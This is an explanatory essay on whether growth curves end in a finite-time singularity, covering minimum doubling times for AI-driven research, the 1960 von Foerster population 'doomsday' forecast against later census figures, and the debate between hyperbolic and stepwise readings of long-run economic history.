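Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can be made arbitrarily short. Suppose that in the simplified Solomonoff example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months, or 3.9 years. The next would have taken about three weeks, but with the minimum it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. From then on growth is exponential, with speed rising 4,096-fold each year. Other minimum times give very different results.

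| Shortest possible doubling | Floor takes effect after | Speed by then | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| one year | 3 years | 4 times the start | 2-fold |
| three months | 3.75 years | 16 times | 16-fold |
| one month | 3.9 years | 32 times | 4,096-fold |
| one week | 3.97 years | 128 times | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |

Each of these paths is identical to the one that reaches infinity until its floor takes effect. A forecaster who saw five doublings, each half as long as the last, would have good reason to expect a singularity six weeks later, but with a one-month floor it would not happen.

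The example assumes that every round doubles speed. If rounds cannot take less than a month but each brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth still accelerates without limit, as it does in yearly steps on Path D. A minimum generation time is enough to rule out a singularity, but ruling out superexponential growth also requires a limit on the percentage gain per round. Ord finds it plausible that the gain is constant, and expects AI progress to pass from an exponential at human speed through a superexponential phase to a much faster exponential at machine speed, before it levels off. Under those assumptions, the long-run label is "faster exponential", as on Path B, and the Type I phase is temporary.

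### How short real rounds can get

The feedback loops of AI research differ in length. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI agent that rewrites the software around it, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting the software around it to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself gets better.

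Training is probably the slowest part of the software loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows the limits of these methods, and that there is no direct evidence on how far time-intensive work would slow progress.

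Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would prolong a software explosion. If the initial training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the parameters are very extreme. With a 30-day run, it takes about twice as long and more than seven months. Cutting the training run by 70% therefore shortens the explosion by only about a third. Forethought concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, but describes the work as a rough research note.

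Hardware loops are longer. Chan and colleagues note that better AI software can go back into research almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that across industry in general, most factories take one to two years to build and some specialized equipment takes over a year to arrive. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the best current practice for a large plant. AI-run construction crews working around the clock might cut construction time to three to six months.

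These figures don't translate directly into a minimum doubling time, because an economy has many projects under way at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses official US data on what 398 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast industry could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work, technology otherwise stayed the same and people reinvested all output. With plants staffed around the clock and no delays, it could grow 79% a year. Delays matter more at this speed than they do today, because capital tied up in an unfinished building could have been multiplying elsewhere. If buildings tied up capital for two years and equipment for six months, growth would still be 46% a year, a doubling every 18 months.

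The loop as a whole is much slower than some of its parts. A $30,000 robot that does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks, but making more robots also requires steel, machine tools and buildings, which take longer to pay for themselves. The essay's main estimate, which allows for costlier mining and energy and for average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, is growth of 59% a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought had reached a similar result in 2025. If people consume as much as standard economic models suggest, growth drops to 32%, almost exactly Path B.

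Power supply could lower these rates. In a fully electric economy, the 79% falls to 45% with solar panels and batteries and to 50% with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* points out that solar panels take about a year to repay the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran on them alone could not grow by more than about 100% a year unless it used less electricity per unit of output.

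All of these rates assume fixed technology, so they describe a faster exponential. Better machines could raise them, which is why *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents its figures as a conservative estimate. A singularity would require improvements that keep shortening build times without limit, and the evidence on construction and training includes no example of this.

### Fast growth without a singularity

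Ord's result means that a forecast no longer reaches infinity on a particular date, but the rest of the forecast may change little. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI fully automated AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Their calculation starts with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17 months. If the doublings continued on this pattern without end, efficiency would reach infinity before month 19.

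The ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, far less than a training run takes today. If no doubling could take less than a month, that minimum would take effect after about 15 months, and progress would then be 4.5 times as fast as at the start. With a three-month minimum, progress would reach only 1.5 times its starting speed. Over the next few years, whether the minimum is one month or three matters far more than whether the curve has a singularity.

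It also depends on how long AI companies' research cycles take, which outsiders can't observe because the companies don't regularly publish this. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models and for improving them afterwards.

The theorem is also little reassurance about safety. Ord warns that research could become dangerously fast even if AI only sped up the path that human researchers would have followed. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

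## Fitting a hyperbola: the population forecast for November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would go to infinity on about 13 November 2026. The lead author was Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois. He wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). They fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and stated how large the error in the date might be. Few forecasts of a singularity include both a stated error and a date early enough to check. This date has now passed, and the world has around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

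### Why a larger population might grow faster

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that crowding need not slow the growth of a species that can communicate. Biologists usually assume that crowding does slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises. People, however, can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts like one player in a two-player game against nature. A larger population then has better protection from hazards and better living conditions.

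They expressed this by letting the growth rate, which is the birth rate minus the death rate, rise with the number of people N:

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k).

This is the power law with a feedback exponent ε of 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date of the singularity, which the authors called "doomsday", and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. If k is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola, like Path D. The economist Michael Kremer later built a growth model on a similar idea, that more people have more ideas.

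### Three constants from 24 estimates

The authors found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and checked that these did not merely copy one another. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the constants that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. It gave

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
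- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion.

In the fitted curve, world population is 179 billion divided by roughly the number of years left until November 2026. The estimated feedback exponent is 1.01, which is not statistically different from 1. Population estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

The formula also gives the time to the next doubling. Because k is almost 1, the population doubles when the time left has halved, so each doubling takes 0.50 times the years left. The article gives 0.445, a misprint or miscalculation that does not follow from its own general formula. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960 and five years in 2016, close to what 0.445 implies. The correct figures are 34 years and 5.5 years.

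To show the fit, the authors plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the years left until t₀. The formula then becomes log N = log K − k log(t₀ − t), a straight line with slope −k. But the fit itself has to supply t₀, the date from which the horizontal axis counts back. If the true date is 2027 and someone counts back from 2050 instead, the slope is still almost right at the time of Christ, at −1.01, but it steepens to −1.33 by 1958. A bend at the recent end is therefore a sign that the date is wrong.

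When the data are scattered, a different exponent can hide much of that bend. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) discusses a 2001 study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with three assumed singularity dates. The best exponent k was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko finds that all three dates allow decent fits up to 2000. So even with forty more years of data, someone free to adjust the exponent could move the singularity by two decades.

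Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/N against the calendar year. If k is 1, then 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so nobody has to guess the date beforehand. Physicists often use this plot for quantities that diverge, but Yakovenko knows of no demographic paper that uses it.

### What the stated error covered

On the fitted curve, a population estimate that is 7% too high implies that about 7% fewer years remain before the singularity. That error is about 140 years at the time of Christ, 16 years in 1800 and only five in 1958, so the most recent estimates largely determine the date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that, with their formula and the evidence of his own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years.

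They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true of calendar time but misleading about growth. Under the formula, population rose 28-fold between the time of Christ and 1958, which is fewer than five doublings, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

The error of 5.5 years has the same problem. If the other two constants stay fixed, shifting the date by that much in either direction gives a population between 2.6 and 3.0 billion for 1960, but between 15 and 131 billion for 2020. This range covers only the scatter of the data around the curve and assumes that the growth law continues to hold.

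### The formula against the record

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, puts the world population at roughly 3 billion when the forecast appeared. In *News just in* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart gives 4 billion for 1974 and 8 billion for 2022. Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, reports the United Nations (UN) figure of 5.3 billion for 1990. Moffett (1994) gives 5.6 billion for the summer of 1994, and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gives 5.8 billion for 1997. Current UN figures are about 6.2 billion for 2000 and 7.9 billion for 2020.

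| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Formula compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2% too high |
| 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 9% too high |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

The hyperbola gave good forecasts for thirty years. An exponential that continued the average growth rate of 1926 to 1960, about 1.2% a year, would have given 4.3 billion people in 1990, which is 19% too low. By 2020 the exponential was more accurate. It gives 6.1 billion, still about a fifth too low, while the hyperbola is off by a factor of more than three.

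The lines crossed in about 1994, when the formula's growth rate was 3% and its singularity was about 33 years away. From then on the formula almost exactly follows Path D, with the starting level of 1 representing 5.6 billion people. The real population grew by about half in those 33 years. The formula gives 2 trillion people a month before the singularity.

### The growth rate turned first

The failure began before the crossing in 1994, and Yakovenko's plot of 1/N reveals it sooner. On that plot, a straight line through two recorded populations reaches zero at the singularity date implied by a simple hyperbola through those points. If world population had followed one such hyperbola, every pair of points would give the same date. The calculation uses the rounded figures above and Hart's 1 billion for 1805 and 2 billion for 1926.

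| Period | Implied date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1805–1926 | 2047 |
| 1926–1960 | 2028 |
| 1960–1974 | 2016 |
| 1974–1990 | 2039 |
| 1990–2022 | 2085 |
| 2022–2026 | about 2130 |

Population data from the years just before the article give a date of 2028, within a year or two of its result. In the 1960s and early 1970s the population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the formula predicted, and the date moved earlier. Growth then slowed to an average of 1.8% between 1974 and 1990, when the formula required 2.2%, and the date began to move later. By 1990 it was more than a decade later than forecast, although the population was still 5% above the curve. The curve took about twenty years from 1974 to catch up with the population.

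Changes in the gap between births and deaths caused both movements. Gibbs recounts that medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates quickly in much of the world while birth rates stayed high. Birth rates then fell too. Hart reports a drop from 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 today, and from five children per woman to 2.2. Population kept rising because poorer countries had so many young people, as Moffett explained in 1994.

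### Letters, checks and the day itself

*Science* printed letters from the article's critics that March, among them Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) in *Doomsday*, along with a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote in June and also received a reply. Much of the dispute concerned what drives population. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality and expected stable behavior. The natural scientists on the other side stressed that people enlarge their resources by communicating, and they saw an unstable process in the data.

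The last reply, in April 1962, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The distinction matters for reading the 1960 article because its subtitle is conditional: population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

For the next quarter of a century, population counts supported the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In 1987 the population was about 5 billion, while the formula gave 4.7 billion. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Richard Fowler also found that growth depended on the square of the population, which is the same law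 with k equal to 1. All of these were published after the growth rate peaked in the 1960s. A quantity can keep up with a forecast long after its growth rate has started to fall, especially if it began ahead of the forecast.

Willms reported in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, a 2010 conference talk, that the population was still above the model's forecast at the halfway point in 1994, but that data since 1960 no longer supported the model. MacEachern says the model began to falter in about 1993. The actual and forecast populations were so close in those years that small revisions to the population estimates are enough to explain the difference between the two accounts.

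The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at the Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and pointed out that the article itself gave an error of 5.5 years. The day does roughly fit the calculation, because 0.87 of the way through 2026 is the middle of November.

Von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people either. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), he was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would cause. Von Foerster and his co-authors ended their paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. They estimated that this would require halving the birth rate and cutting the average family to just over two children. They noted that proposals then in circulation included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

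This complicates some judgments of the article made as the date approached. Cohen said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, in which growth depends only on population size, but von Foerster and his coauthors discussed lower fertility at length as the way out. Javier Birchenall assessed the article in *Science* in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the model's innovation, its early successes and its eventual failure, but objects that he missed the humor. Rocha, who had discussed the article with von Foerster, remembers its purpose as showing that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should act before finite resources forced a change.

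The birth rate has halved, and the average family is close to the size the authors wanted. That does not make the forecast a success, because they expected the decline to come from a deliberate control mechanism, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. In most countries fertility fell without anything so centralized.

### One hyperbola or two

Historians have revised the early population estimates since 1960, and the revisions affect the longest part of the fit. Yakovenko went back to the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, he finds, growth was roughly exponential and extremely slow, at 0.036% a year, which doubles a population in about 1,900 years. After that it speeded up gently. A growth rate with two parts describes this stretch well:

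growth rate = 1/T + N/C.

The first part is constant, and the second is proportional to the population N, so it exceeds the first once N is large enough. With T at 2,800 years and C at 1,090 billion person-years, this curve follows the data up to about 1700. It also has a finite-time singularity, but in the year 3130.

Around 1700 the population starts growing much faster than that curve. Yakovenko fits the next three centuries with the same equation and new constants, which put the singularity in 2030. The two curves cross in 1693, where the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is some decades later, but 1693 doesn't mark a particular event because it is just the year when the two fitted curves cross.

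On this account, a hyperbola with its singularity in the 2020s or 2030s describes about three hundred years of population growth, not two thousand. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, half of the 190 million on Yakovenko's earlier curve. The two curves agree only around 1700, when both give 580 million. Forecasts by Charlemagne and Elizabeth I would therefore have been much further off than the 1960 paper estimated. Even with perfect data and the right equation, they would have dated the singularity about eleven centuries too late, because the change that brought it forward had not happened yet.

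After 2000, 1/N stops falling along the straight line. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. His curve passes close to every data point from 1700 to 2023 but already looks wrong for 2026. The UN's figure of about 8.3 billion is above his peak, though he fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower. His curve also has growth slowing to 0.4% a year by 2026, but the population grew about 0.9% a year as it went from 8.0 to 8.3 billion in four years. The UN expects the peak in the 2080s, at 10.3 billion according to Hart.

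### Other laws through the same points

The 1960 fit showed that the population's growth rate had long been rising along with its size, so a constant rate was the wrong description. Taking this into account improved the forecasts for 1970 to 1990. The fit did not show that the rise would end in a singularity, because curves without one can fit the same data.

For example, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe population from 1929 to 1978 with the curve exp((t/58.6)^1.52), where t is the number of years since the start. This is Type I growth, like Path C. They also fit the same period with a law in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population size, and this law has a singularity, possibly as early as 2053. The two curves agree fairly well over the half-century of data, but only the second reaches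 infinity. A singularity in 2053 would be 27 years later than the hyperbola's, a difference five times the error stated in 1960.

The fit also could not identify the mechanism. Yakovenko obtains his equation by assuming that population and civilization's achievements each speed up the growth of the other. He notes that Fulvio Corsi and Didier Sornette derived the same pair of equations for speculative bubbles, with the price of an asset and the money invested in it in place of achievements and people. A good match to the curve supports equally any mechanism that produces it, including von Foerster's coalitions against nature.

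Forecasts depend on how past growth is explained. In von Foerster's version, a larger population improves living conditions, and better conditions raise the growth rate. Better conditions had that effect only as long as they lowered death rates more than birth rates. Zaccone and Trachenko place the switch from faster-than-exponential to slower-than-exponential growth at around 1970, and suggest that rising education may have caused it. All 24 estimates came from before that switch. A demographer could not have anticipated it from the population totals alone, but had some chance of doing so by asking why births exceeded deaths.

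## Choosing between one accelerating curve and a series of faster exponentials

World population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s, but growth in world output slowed much less, because people kept getting richer while having fewer children. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas it took thousands of years to double when farming began. Economists agree that the growth rate has risen enormously but disagree about how it rose.

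On one reading, a single feedback has sped up growth as the economy has grown, for ten thousand years or more. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the size of the economy would then follow a curve that keeps bending upwards. On the other reading, the growth rate was steady for long stretches and jumped a few times, most recently around the Industrial Revolution. The plot would then be a few straight lines joined end to end, each far steeper than the last.

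### More people, more ideas

The theory behind the continuous reading comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two older assumptions. The first is that a person can use an idea without using it up, so a discovery can benefit everyone. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until income was back near subsistence.

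Suppose the amount of land is fixed. As technology improves, the land can feed more people at the same income, so population grows in proportion to technological progress. If everyone is equally likely to discover an improvement, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, and technology improves twice as fast. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size. This is the power law with a feedback exponent of 1, which Path D follows. Von Foerster had fitted the same law in 1960 but explained it differently.

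Kremer tested the prediction on world population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer estimated an exponent of 1.22 (standard error 0.11) from data up to 1960, and 1.03 in another version of the regression. Both are far above zero, the value a constant growth rate would give.

Kremer's other test compares regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have had faster technological change and faster population growth, and Kremer found that they did. By the time European ships reconnected the regions, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, and the people on tiny Flinders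 Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on estimates of the world total. But there are only a handful of regions, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could instead explain why it came first. The comparison also concerns the cause of growth more than the shape of the curve, because a large region could have outgrown a small one even if both grew at a steady rate within each era.

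### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson instead describes two million years of world output as three exponential "modes" in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Each mode is a way of making a living with its own doubling time, and a new mode takes over once it has grown large enough to matter.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
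| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% a year |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% a year |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% a year |

Each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before, and each of the first two multiplied world output by a few hundred before its successor took over. Hanson extrapolated from this pattern that a new mode might appear within the next century with a doubling time measured in days, though he cautioned that the evidence was weak. If the next speed-up matched one of the last two, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. At sixteen days, it would grow about seven-million-fold in a year.

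World output has grown about 185-fold since 1700. If the industrial mode, like earlier modes, ends after output has grown between 200-fold and 500-fold, then at 3% growth the next mode would begin between about 2022 and the early 2050s.

These numbers are much less firm than they look. The 6.3 years is how long the economy would take to double once industry made up all of it. In the fitted model, industry complements farming, so the transition is gradual, and the world has never grown at anything like 11% a year. An earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), put the present doubling time at 15 years and the next one at between one month and four years. Fitting the same history differently therefore changed the next mode's doubling time from as much as four years to days. The sample is also tiny, with only three modes and two transitions between them.

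Another weakness is that no mechanism explains the modes. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that industry existed two million years ago and has grown ever since, at first too small to notice. Roodman points this out and knows of no simple theory that uses the state of the economy to predict jumps between modes.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were real breaks or ordinary noise around a single accelerating trend. He described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

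His growth law for world output Y is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock.

B is the same as the feedback exponent ε, and δ is a small constant for wear and loss. The shocks matter because their effects compound. A plague in 3000 BCE shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so the damage is still there centuries later. Earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as measurement error, which ignores this effect.

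Roodman's preferred series, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, gives an exponent of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Statistical tests clearly reject a constant growth rate. Roodman also simulated thousands of alternative histories from the fitted law. In those that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. The dates vary widely. In one set of twenty, output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one history and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

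That tiny probability is calculated on the assumption that the fitted law is right, as was the 5.5-year margin of error in the 1960 population forecast. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make a singularity merely possible, but it did not.

The exponent and the date depend on which data he used.

| Data | Exponent | Median date of infinity |
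|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
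| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |

In the rows with lower and higher early output, Roodman divided or multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and changed later ones by less. The exponent stays well above zero throughout, so the finding of acceleration does not depend on the size of the ancient economy. But all seven series include the Industrial Revolution, which affects the finding far more.

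### How the fitted law compares with the record

Roodman's series and fitted constants let us check the law period by period. The last column gives the growth rate the law implies for the size of the world economy in the middle of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.016% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.10% |
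| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.24% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.33% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.44% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.59% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.85% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.3% | 4.4% |

Growth rates in the table span a factor of a thousand, and the law is never off by more than a factor of about four, which is impressive for a formula with so few constants. But growth was below the rate the law gives for seventeen centuries, above it from 1700 to 1973, and below it again since then. Such long runs on one side would be unlikely if the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, and Roodman's own test rejects independence.

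Roodman also refitted the model at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the faster growth before those dates. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

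At the 2019 level of output, the fitted law gives growth of nearly 7% a year, about twice the actual rate. If the exponent is 0.55 and the true growth rate is 3.4%, the figure for 2025, the singularity is 53 years away instead of about 20. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved Roodman's median date for the singularity from 2031 to 2047. With another economist's output series, also ending in 2000, the median date was 2022.

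Growth between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE also fits the hyperbola poorly. It averaged 0.07% a year, a doubling time of about a thousand years, which is close to Hanson's farming mode. Under the fitted law, the growth rate should have risen roughly tenfold over those six thousand years, but in the series it rose, fell and ended lower than it began. Hanson's reading fits this period better, if the figures can be trusted.

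### What the early figures are made of

Most of the early data come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). They wrote of their estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer relied on these estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and Roodman used them up to 1400. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose work dominates long-run estimates of output, also drew heavily on them for the period before 1500. The same review found only two serious attempts at a long-run series of world output. Because studies of the distant past share their sources, agreement between them is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

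Figures for output are weaker still, since they require an income per person as well as a population. Roodman sets income per person in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year in 1990 dollars, Maddison's figure for subsistence. Between the few dates for which Maddison has estimates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population, so most of the output series adds little information to the population series. His series has income falling between 1300 and 1400, when survivors of the Black Death in Europe probably became richer.

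The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, instead filled the same gap by measuring how income and population growth moved together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, and projecting that relationship back a million years. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from an era when the Malthusian link was already breaking. Maddison estimates that income per person fell from $467 to $453 in the first thousand years of the Common Era, while De Long estimates that it rose from $404 to $494. De Long also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

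Roodman takes error ranges for population from a database that climate modelers use. The ranges are plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000. The database gives no probability that the true figure lies within them.

### Garfinkel's case against a long hyperbola

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined these sources and several archaeological ones. He found very little support for the hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks it at least as likely that growth sped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

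Garfinkel's central argument is that data from before 1700 are needed to decide the question. Growth rose after 1700, and a power law fitted to a series that contains one large rise will show a positive exponent whatever caused it. The two readings make different predictions about growth before 1700. If Kremer is right, growth was already speeding up in farming societies before industrialization. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reports a regression on population figures up to 1700 only. The exponent lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth, and its top is close to Roodman's 0.55, so the regression rules out little.

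Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists count the dated remains from each period in a region and treat the total as a rough guide to how many people lived there. Some of these studies show population surging within a particular millennium, around when intensive farming began. That favors jumps over a single accelerating curve, but he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon dates are useless for this purpose.

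The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the accelerating reading in the same comment thread, thought a regression on noisy yearly rates was the wrong test and argued for comparing widely spaced points instead. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous ten thousand years, but in Roodman's series it grew only 49-fold. A 13,000-fold rise would mean the world had only about 15,000 people in 10,000 BCE, which no one believes.

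The argument is strong if the figure for 1 CE is right, and Christiano acknowledged that most of the relevant error lies in the centuries after it. If the population was 75% larger than estimated in 1 CE and 25% smaller in 1700, the limits of the ranges above, then output grew by 0.045% a year before 1 CE and by 0.046% a year from then until 1700, so the data are just barely compatible with the same average rate in both periods. But two errors that large in exactly the directions needed would be a coincidence, so some acceleration before 1700 is more likely than not. The record is too poor to show whether the acceleration was smooth.

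Roodman mainly replied that Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis too narrowly. A growth rate proportional to size requires an exponent of 1, but any exponent above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He also argued that a claim such as "tended to be roughly proportional" can't be tested until someone specifies how large and how independent the errors are. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he considered the radiocarbon evidence the best part of Garfinkel's work.

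The rest of the exchange was about causes. Garfinkel pointed to many differences between farming and industrial economies, including fossil fuels, fast transport, literacy, modern finance and organized research, and doubted that one equation with fixed constants could describe both. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, because if they change independently, some come earlier than others and their combined effect rises smoothly. Garfinkel thought they changed together, over a few centuries, because each helped bring about the others. He also suggested that potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-time gain, account for much of the population growth after 1500.

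Simplicity does not settle the choice either, though three exponentials need more constants than one power law and each constant is another chance to fit noise. Garfinkel gives as much weight to what historians know about how farming and industrial economies worked as to simplicity. Garfinkel also finds that Kremer's theory probably exaggerates the role of innovation in early farming, and that with newer estimates of one key parameter it may no longer produce hyperbolic growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which is about as strong a conclusion as the data support.

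### Two centuries of steady growth in rich countries

The best data are the most recent and come from rich countries. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting trend up or down in the growth rate, and is now nearly thirty times as high. If the growth rate had followed a power law in income with an exponent of 0.55, the rate would have risen more than sixfold.

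The modes reading predicts this long period of steady growth. World output looks less steady because countries such as Japan and China grew very quickly while catching up, which raised the world's growth rate for a few decades before the effect faded.

The period since 1973 is stronger evidence against the hyperbola than the flat thousand years after 1 CE, even though it is much shorter. Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, not with the passage of time. Output did not double in the first millennium, so the law predicts little rise in the growth rate over that period. Since 1973 output has more than quadrupled, and according to the fitted law the growth rate should have become 2.3 times as high. Instead it fell from 4.8% a year in the postwar boom to an average of 3.3%.

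A supporter of the hyperbola can reply that falling birth rates broke part of the feedback in Kremer's account, in which more output leads to more people, who have more ideas. The old law would then describe the world before 1960 well but would not apply since, unless something else, such as AI researchers, takes the place of the missing people. This defense means giving up the 2047 date, which assumes that the feedback never weakened.

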